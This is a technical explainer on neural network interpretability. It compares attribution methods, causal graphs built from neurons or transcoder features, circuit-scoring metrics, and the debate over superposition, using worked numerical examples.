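| Normalisation | Divides the numbers in the residual stream by their overall size | Freeze the size |
| Activation gate (SiLU) | Multiplies a number *z* by σ(*z*), which lies between 0 and 1 | Freeze σ(*z*) |
| Attention | Adds up information from several token positions, using a weight for each | Freeze the weights |
| Product | Multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input | Halve the gradient |

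Plain gradients give misleading scores when they pass through normalisation. If every number in the residual stream doubled, their overall size would double too, and the normalised result would stay the same. The scores from gradient times activation add up to the effect of scaling all the numbers together, which here is roughly zero, even though everything the next layer receives comes from these numbers. If the overall size is frozen, the scores add up to the normalised result.

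The activation gate causes a similar problem. SiLU turns an input of −1.28 into −0.28, but its gradient there is zero, so gradient times activation would give the input a score of 0. With the gate frozen at 0.22, the score is −1.28 × 0.22, or about −0.28, which matches SiLU's output.

The gradients have to be halved because each neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the neuron's activation is 6. The gradient is 2 for the sum of 3 and 3 for the sum of 2, so multiplying each sum by its gradient gives two scores of 6, which total 12. Halving the gradients makes each score 3, and the total matches the activation of 6. Without halving, a path's score would double at every MLP it crosses, growing by a factor of 1,024 after ten MLPs. The equal split is a convention, though, since setting either sum to zero would remove the whole activation.

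Arora and colleagues proved that, with these changes, RelP has the sum-to-output property without the many small steps that integrated gradients requires. As with heatmaps, a correct total is not evidence that the individual shares are right.

### Nodes, edges and flows

Arora and colleagues use three formulas. In each, a letter stands for a unit's activation on the prompt, and the gradients come from the altered backward pass:

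node score of *v* = *v* × ∂*m*/∂*v*

edge from *s* to *t* = *s* × ∂*t*/∂*s*

flow from *s* through *t* = (edge from *s* to *t* ÷ *t*) × node score of *t*

The node score is gradient times input, applied to a unit inside the network. It measures how much of the output passes through that unit. An edge weight measures how much of the target's activation comes from the source. The flow converts the edge weight into units of the output, so edges in different parts of the graph are comparable. With a second prompt for comparison, the node score uses the difference between the unit's activations on the two prompts instead of its activation on one.

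A network with two inputs and one neuron is enough to try them out:

*h* = ReLU(1.5*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 2*h*

With *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 4. The node score of *h* is 2 × 2 = 4, because the whole output passes through it. The edge from *x*₁ to *h* is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the edge from *x*₂ is 1 × −1 = −1, and together they give the neuron's activation of 2. The flows are 3 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6 for *x*₁ and −1 ÷ 2 × 4 = −2 for *x*₂, which sum to the output of 4. (If the neuron also had a constant term, the constant would take a share of its own.)

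These flows correctly divide up the output that the network produced, but they do not reliably predict the effect of ablation. Setting *x*₂ to 0 raises the output from 4 to 6, as its flow of −2 suggests. But setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 4, not by 6, because the ReLU keeps the neuron's output from falling below zero. A large intervention can switch a neuron off and so change the calculation.

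Flows also show whether an edge raises or lowers the output. The edge's own sign can mislead, because neurons in models like Llama can have negative activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −2 and a negative weight to the output, so that it raises the output by 4. An edge of −3 into this neuron seems to lower the output, but its flow is −3 ÷ −2 × 4 = 6, so it raises the output.

### Direct and total effects

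One neuron can influence another both directly and through neurons in the layers between them. For example, if *a* = 2, *b* = 3*a* = 6 and *c* = *a* + *b* = 8, the direct effect of *a* on *c* is 2. Another 6 reaches *c* through *b*, so the total effect is 8.

If the edges showed total effects, *c* would receive 8 from *a* and 6 from *b*. That makes 14, although its activation is 8, because the influence that passes from *a* through *b* would count twice. The direct effects, 2 from *a* and 6 from *b*, add up to 8. To compute direct effects, Arora and colleagues block gradients through the MLPs between the source and the target. A direct effect can still pass through attention heads to another token position. In their tests on subject-verb agreement, graphs with direct edges were more faithful than graphs of the same size with total-effect edges.

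Node scores, by contrast, measure a neuron's total effect on the output through all paths, so adding up the scores of neurons in different layers would count the same influence several times.

### Learned features as nodes

The other main approach replaces the neurons with learned features from a transcoder, a second model that imitates an MLP layer. In the form that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use, the transcoder computes a long list of feature activations *z* from the MLP's input *x* and then reconstructs the MLP's output from that list:

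*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

output ≈ *Dz* + *d*

Training sets the weights *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *d*, and *f* is a nonlinear function. Each active feature adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. This makes edges easy to compute, because a feature's influence on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a weight, with no nonlinear MLP in between to approximate.

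Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the MLP in layer *i* is

*ŷ*⁽ⁱ⁾ = *D*₁ᵢ*z*⁽¹⁾ + *D*₂ᵢ*z*⁽²⁾ + … + *D*ᵢᵢ*z*⁽ⁱ⁾

where *z*⁽¹⁾ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, *D*₁ᵢ holds the weights with which they write to layer *i*, and so on. Training minimises the squared difference between the real and the reconstructed outputs, plus a penalty for active features. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

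Writing to many layers shortens the graph. For a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, transcoders that each covered one layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The one-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if this happens in the original model too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

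Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, while RelP on neurons needs no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, would take roughly 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

### A copy that matches one prompt

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy of the original because errors in one layer distort the input to the next. In a test on an 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only half of the prompts.

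Researchers adapt the copy to one prompt so that it matches the original exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, lists the necessary changes. The copy reuses the original's normalisation sizes and attention weights from that prompt. Each transcoder's output also gets a recorded correction equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The resulting local replacement model has the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt.

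The graph represents the recorded corrections as error nodes. If an MLP adds 10 to a number in the residual stream and the active features supply only 8, an error node supplies the other 2. Error nodes have edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so anyone tracing the graph backwards has to stop when they reach one.

The exact match is therefore guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features work as the original does. The correction of 2 also stays the same if someone changes an earlier feature, even though the real MLP might then have added something quite different. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

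The edges are also exact only in a limited sense. Hanna and Ameisen describe theirs as exact direct effects, given the frozen attention and normalisation. The edges into a feature add up to the input of its nonlinear function, just as 3 and −1 add up to 2 in the small network above. The basic calculation comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Its algorithm extended paths back from the output one step at a time, kept only the strongest, and merged them into a single graph so that it did not count shared sections twice.

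### Cutting the weak nodes and edges

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the logits, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. *ADAG* leaves out the influence of a special marker at the start of the text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. The marker probably received so much because attention heads often attend to it when no other token is relevant.

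Ameisen and colleagues instead rank the nodes by their influence along every path to the output. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their sum. In the small network, *x*₁ gets a share of 0.75 and *x*₂ a share of 0.25. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and adding up paths of every length gives

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

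where *A* is the table of shares and *I* is the identity matrix. *B* then contains the influence of every node on every other. Because the shares ignore signs, a node that holds the answer back ranks as highly as an equally strong node that supports it.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together have 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that together have 98 per cent of the remaining influence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts with the 4,096 most influential features and uses thresholds of 80 and 95 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen to keep the graphs manageable, so a node missing from a pruned graph may still have had an effect.

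### Labelling the nodes

At first, a node is identified only by its layer and index number. To label it, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. This is fairly easy for nodes near the input, which often respond to a particular word, and for nodes near the output, which often promote one, but harder for nodes in the middle.

Arora and colleagues labeled Llama's neurons with existing automatic descriptions. For each neuron, a language model had written 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model had tried to predict the neuron's activations from each. The description that gave the best predictions became the label.

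*ADAG* argues that looking at the text where a neuron fires is often not enough. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens do not explain a neuron's activation well. *ADAG* therefore computes which prompt tokens contributed to the activation and which output logits the neuron raised or lowered, and has language models write labels for both. To score a label, another model predicts these contributions or effects from the label alone. On the state capitals questions, the average correlation between predicted and real input contributions was 0.77 for automatic labels and 0.78 for human labels. For effects on the output, it was 0.81 for automatic labels and 0.65 for human labels. The automatic labels had an advantage, because *ADAG* generates several candidates and keeps the one that scores best on this measure.

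Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was specific to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The texts that activated it were consistent with both labels. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for a feature related to, say, refusing harmful requests.

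### Testing the graph on the original network

Gradients and labels produce only a hypothesis about the network, so the last step is to test it by intervening on the original network. Hanna and Ameisen did this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open language model, continues with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" led to features that promote "a" or "an", which led to the output. This suggested that the model had already selected "accountant" as a later word and produced "an" because of it.

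Setting such planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" where it had been right. In smaller versions of Qwen-3, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. These results are good evidence that the planning features matter, but they don't show that the features act through the route in the graph. The "accountant" features might instead raise the logit of "an" directly. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while freezing all the others, which leaves only the direct route. The effects were much weaker, so the features in between carried much of the original effect. None of these interventions had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because the model defaults to "a", the more common word.

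Some interventions are much weaker tests. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, they kept the attention weights frozen, as they had when computing the edges. A direct edge is then almost certain to pass the test, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced it. They point out that the real test is whether the effect continues as predicted through later nodes. They also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the answer, and they reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Such interventions can show that a group of features can influence the answer, but they are poor evidence of how much the group originally contributed.

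### Scoring a circuit

Interventions on a few nodes do not show whether the circuit as a whole accounts for the behaviour. For this, Arora and colleagues use two scores that earlier circuit studies had introduced. Both require running the original network with parts of it ablated:

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] ÷ [*m*(full) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] ÷ [*m*(full) − *m*(none)]

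Here *m*(full) is the average output of the intact network over a set of prompts, and *m*(none) is the average with every node ablated. For *m*(circuit), the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and for *m*(rest) they ablate the circuit.

Suppose the logit of the right verb exceeds that of the wrong one by 5 in the full network and by 1 with everything ablated. The difference is 4.2 with the circuit alone and 1.4 with the rest of the network alone. Faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.8, so the circuit preserves 80 per cent of the behaviour. Completeness is (1.4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.1, so 10 per cent remains without the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 because, despite the name, a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

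The two scores can conflict. A circuit that leaves out backup units can have a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness close to 1. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, which is an error. For example, a circuit that omits the neurons that suppress the correct verb might give a lead of 5.8 and a score of 1.2. Because the formula averages over prompts before dividing, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others can still score close to 1.

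Both scores also depend on what counts as a node. When the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention heads keep running in all four conditions. The lead of 1 that remains when every neuron is ablated comes from the rest of the network, and the formula subtracts it. So a faithfulness of 0.8 means the circuit recovers 80 per cent of what the MLP neurons add to the behaviour, but it may explain much less than 80 per cent of how the model produces its answer.

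## Are single neurons the right nodes?

RelP and similar methods can trace a graph through either a network's own neurons or learned features. Until 2026 most researchers chose learned features, because they expected a graph of neurons to be far too large and its nodes to have no particular meaning. Recent experiments show much more clearly how few neurons can account for a behaviour (sparsity) than whether a person can say what each neuron does (meaning).

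### The case against neurons

The early evidence from language models was discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay defending neurons, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Elhage and colleagues had already written in 2022 that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models.

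Superposition, in which concepts share neurons, would explain these results. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, note that sharing can work when few concepts are active at once, because the network can then recover which combination of concepts produced a given pattern of activations. Superposition would be a serious problem for causal graphs of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* warned that an interpretable feature typically combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of neurons could become intractably large.

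Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In one, the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, "dog" and "car". "Dog" raises both neurons, while "car" raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron responds to both dogs and cars, although the network has as many neurons as features.

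### The case against learned features

Learned features reproduce the network's activations imperfectly, and the errors can make its predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for a single layer, and a circuit study needs learned features in many layers. It is also two years old and rests on extrapolated scaling curves.

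Arora and colleagues name two further problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a concept with one feature in a small learned set has several narrower features in a larger set. A feature for dogs might become one for each breed, so the nodes in a graph depend on how many features were trained. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases where a more specific one does. A feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already carries that information. A graph for a prompt about snakes would then have no node for the letter, even if the model used it. Anyone who wants to follow a network through its own training also has to repeat the training of the features.

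A more basic worry is that a direction in activation space may not stand for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary features behave this way. The problem could also affect neurons, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream.

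### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the network should give "does" a higher probability than "do", because the verb has to agree with "athlete" even though "managers" is closer. The benchmark has four sentence patterns, and each sentence has a partner that needs the other form of the verb. For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the nodes of Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to test the ranking. They kept the highest-ranked nodes, set the other nodes of the same kind to their average activations, and measured faithfulness and completeness for circuits of different sizes.

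Earlier studies underestimated neurons because they compared learned features with the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. An MLP first computes these activations, then multiplies them by a weight matrix to produce the output that it adds to the residual stream. The coordinates of this output, like those of the residual stream, have no particular meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, circuits with similar scores were about 100 times smaller. The most important neurons were also spread more evenly through the network than the most important output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers.

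With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons, a tiny fraction of the model's total, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. If anything, the comparison favored learned features, because their circuits could include error nodes.

The main result also held in two sizes of Gemma 2, another open language model, where using more learned features made little difference. In Llama, neurons kept their advantage over the other parts of the network when the researchers ranked nodes without the partner sentences, which matters because most real prompts have no obvious partner. But agreement is a simple behaviour that depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, and the sentences follow templates. So the experiment gives little idea of how many neurons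 a long argument or a refusal would need.

### A hundred thousand edges

The edges were much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges, and kept the edges with the largest flows. Their best method reached over 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10 per cent of the candidates, but by their own count of possible edges it is at least 20 per cent. They may have counted every ordered pair of neurons, a million in all, although influence between two neurons can run in only one direction. Even if all 1,000 neurons stayed in the graph, each would send out 100 edges on average, far too many for a person to follow.

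The test also provides limited evidence about edges. Arora and colleagues describe ablating neurons rather than individual edges, with a neuron dropping out of the circuit once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. A high score therefore shows that the strongest edges connect important neurons, but not that the influence between those neurons travels along the edges in the graph.

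### Why transcoders beat neurons in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Their comparison selected neurons by the size of their activations, while Arora and colleagues selected them by attribution, the estimated effect on the output. Activation and attribution can be very different. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01, and neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 4. Multiplying activation by gradient gives an attribution of 0.05 for A and 2 for B. A threshold of 1 on the activations would keep A and discard B.

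Arora and colleagues point out that the 2025 study never applied its own gradient-based tracing to neurons, which would have shown how much the transcoders added. But their agreement experiment used sparse autoencoders, not the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues favour. The experiment shows that the 2025 comparison underrated neurons, but not that neurons match the best learned features.

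### How many neurons a model needs at once

A circuit for one verb may be small because the behaviour is simple. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

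Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders applies here too, because a small rise in the loss of a good model can represent a lot of lost training. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 92.2 per cent excludes a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. They kept 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096), but about 18 per cent of all active neurons, counting the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

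The same study measured 23 open models with the 2.9 per cent limit. In all four families of ordinary, single-MLP models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
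| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The circuit of 200 neurons is consistent with these numbers because it accounts only for the model's preference for one form of a verb over another, whereas the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything about its predictions. The larger numbers probably also overstate how many neurons are needed, since this test ranks neurons by activation size, as the 2025 comparison did. Even so, a readable graph of a large model will cover only a small part of what the model does at each token.

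### Does each neuron have one job?

Tigges and colleagues judged a neuron's meaning by its role in the network rather than by the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

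Cammarata, also at Goodfire, gives a rougher estimate for another model, Qwen3-32B: about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose poles each have one main job can still have two unrelated jobs. The share of neurons with a single job could therefore be much lower than 90 per cent.

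The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history can see it as one job that grew, but the finished neuron alone may seem to have several. Weak activations also make jobs harder to count, because a neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges these difficulties and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

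A neuron can also look confusing because researchers are examining what makes it fire instead of what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on text about the evangelist John. These contexts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. Its automatic description, which covers only when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

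Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to study. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This result is encouraging for causal graphs, although it suggests that a graph may need many nodes to show how a model recalls even one fact.

### Testing the descriptions

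If a neuron has a clear meaning, a short description should predict its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions, then gave these to a judge model. The judge could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject a passage about tax law without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test.

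In a more demanding test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with values that a model had simulated, token by token, from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The percentage is a share of the damage that could be restored, which may be less than the total. If ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were restorable, the simulation would recover about 5.8. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that it identifies everything the neuron responds to.

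All of these tests depend on the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, or prompts written to get around its safety training. People most need an explanation in these situations, because ordinary experience with the model is least useful there.

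Descriptions can also fail on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". They found neurons in the middle layers that track whether the subject noun is singular or plural when the model reads that noun, and neurons in the final layers that track the verb's form at the last word before the verb. This account is sensible but hard to find in the automatic labels. For example, the label for the positive side of neuron 4140 in layer 17 concerns "words indicating qualities or categories", but the researchers read the texts that activated it most and found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages.

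### Is superposition the wrong explanation?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. The best-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car signal seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. If the network was storing the car signal there, later neurons should recover it from the combination of those neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

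Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small one might have a single neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. If these networks relied on superposition, neurons in the small ones should mix unrelated things more, so their readability is fairly strong evidence against superposition in this kind of image classifier. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts.

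Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream but not in its neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and compression everywhere would create too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, but all 32 layers write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. Linsefors's view would fit the finding that circuits made of neurons are much smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, because the outputs would already be compressed.

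Researchers at Anthropic still argue that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to several features depending on the context (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Shone and Dunlap's result does not rule this out, because a neuron that rarely adds two concepts at once could still serve different purposes at different times. Turner and colleagues also describe interference weights, which would remain a problem even with perfect features. Because all features pass through the narrow residual stream, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them that is useless or harmful. Such weights are especially misleading for anyone reading a network directly from its weights. A graph for a single prompt avoids many of them, because it includes an edge only when the source and target are both active.

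### Exact neurons and approximate graphs

Arora and colleagues also call neurons the more faithful choice. Neurons are more faithful as nodes because they belong to the network itself, but a graph of them isn't necessarily a better account of the whole computation. In the agreement tests, neurons and learned features gave circuits of similar size and faithfulness. A graph of neurons also leaves out everything below the cut-off, and RelP still computes the graph's edges with the attention weights frozen.

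In the Goodfire results, discarding weak activations raises the loss only slightly, which is evidence of sparsity but doesn't explain the strong activations. The 95 per cent accuracy is evidence about meaning, specifically about when a neuron fires, but a description can be right about that and still miss the neuron's effect, as with "John". The simulation test comes closest to measuring a description's faithfulness, because the network has to run on the simulated activations. But it replaces one neuron at a time, and a graph of 200 neurons relies on 200 descriptions whose errors could add up.

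## What does the graph show that a heatmap hides?

A causal graph shows the separate routes from each input to the output, which a heatmap cannot, even if some of the graph's labels are wrong. A heatmap gives each input a single score, however many routes there are. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, that score is exactly the sum of the routes' contributions. Very different graphs can therefore correspond to the same heatmap.

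### Adding up the paths

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms. On any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Freezing the ReLUs in that state makes the network linear, so each active hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the active hidden units:

*h*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + …

*y* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …

Substituting the first line into the second turns the output into a sum of terms *x*ᵢ*w*ⱼᵢ*v*ⱼ, one for each path from an input *i* through a hidden unit *j* to the output. Gradient times input collects the terms that start at the same input:

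score of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*w*₁ᵢ*v*₁ + *x*ᵢ*w*₂ᵢ*v*₂ + …

Suppose an input of 2 reaches the output through two units, with weights of 3 and 1 along one path and 1 and −4 along the other. The paths contribute 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and 2 × 1 × −4 = −8, but the heatmap shows only their sum, −2. The same rule applies in a deeper network, with more weights to multiply along each path.

A graph's node and edge scores come from the same list of paths. A unit's node score is the sum of the paths that pass through it, and an edge's flow is the sum of the paths that use it. Adding up paths in this way can reduce a graph to a heatmap, but the heatmap doesn't contain enough information to recover the graph.

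The paths in a graph add up to the scores in a heatmap only if both use the same gradients and the graph is complete. A RelP graph adds up to a RelP heatmap, which can differ from one made with ordinary gradients. Pruning removes paths, and in a graph of learned features, some paths start at error nodes rather than at the prompt's tokens. In either case, the paths from the tokens account for only part of the output.

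Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, derive the same relation for integrated gradients. In the notation of the integrated gradients formula, they define

contribution of a path = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (product of the gradients along the path) dα

The contributions of all paths from one input add up to that input's integrated gradients score, and the contributions of all paths in the network add up to the change in output. Removing a path from a linear network changes the output by that path's contribution, but in a nonlinear network the effect can depend on which other paths remain.

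Listing every path is rarely possible. A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues instead search for the strongest paths. Their algorithm builds paths one neuron at a time. For each partial path, it calculates an upper limit on what any completion could contribute, and it always extends the one with the highest limit. On a network of this size, it found the strongest paths in reasonable time on a laptop.

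### The same heatmap from different networks

Two small networks show what a heatmap can leave out:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂)

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

One network has a separate hidden unit for each input, while the other has a single unit that handles both. When both inputs are 1, both networks output 2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give each input a score of 1 in both networks. Setting one input to zero lowers the output to 1 in both, so a deletion test doesn't distinguish them either. Ablating one hidden unit does, because it lowers the output to 1 in the two-unit network and to 0 in the one-unit network.

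A negative input would tell these two networks apart, because with inputs of 1 and −1 the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Other pairs of networks give the same output on every input. For example, replacing the single unit with two identical copies and halving their outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Any heatmap that depends only on that function, as gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion do, therefore stays the same. But ablating one copy leaves an output of 1, while ablating the original unit leaves 0. This difference matters to anyone who wants to change the network's behaviour by switching off a unit.

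Paths can also cancel. Suppose *x*₃ = 1 feeds two units whose outputs have weights of +3 and −3:

*y* = 3 ReLU(*x*₃) − 3 ReLU(*x*₃)

Both units are active, one path carries +3 and the other −3, and the heatmap gives *x*₃ a score of zero. This score is correct in the sense that removing *x*₃ changes nothing. However, a network may have such a pair of paths because something else controls one of them:

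*y* = 3 ReLU(*x*₃) − 3 ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄)

With *x*₃ = 1 and *x*₄ = 0, the output is still 0, and both gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero produce a blank heatmap. If *x*₄ changes to 1, it turns off the inhibiting unit and the output rises to 3. The graph for the original input already shows the two opposing paths, which would give a reader reason to look for whatever can turn off the inhibition.

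Liu and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in the eye. Some cells in the retina respond to moving objects but not to motion caused by the eye's own movements. All motion excites these cells, but a parallel pathway cancels the excitation when the whole scene moves together. When only the background moves, the net effect is zero even though both pathways are active.

### Scores for hidden units

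Scoring each hidden unit is a compromise between a heatmap and a full graph. Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies integrated gradients to the units inside a network. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a neuron's conductance is the sum of all paths through it. Conductance does distinguish the toy networks. The neurons score 1 each in the two-unit network, the single neuron scores 2 in the one-unit network, and the opposing units score +3 and −3.

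But because conductance is also a sum, it can hide cancellation in later layers. Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and picked out a neuron that was often active without contributing much. On images of a 3, it fired but added almost nothing to the logit for "3". The neuron was in the first hidden layer, so 16,384 paths connected it to that logit through the next two layers. Many paths were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled out. The positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the same neuron had a big net effect on another digit's logit.

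Liu and colleagues also found that the fraction of paths they needed to reconstruct the neuron's effects was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of downstream neurons they needed. But those two layers have 64 times as many paths as neurons, so the actual numbers of paths and neurons needed are similar.

Units can also work in groups. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) computed contributions for the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A channel is the feature map of one filter. The study used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find channels that tend to act together.

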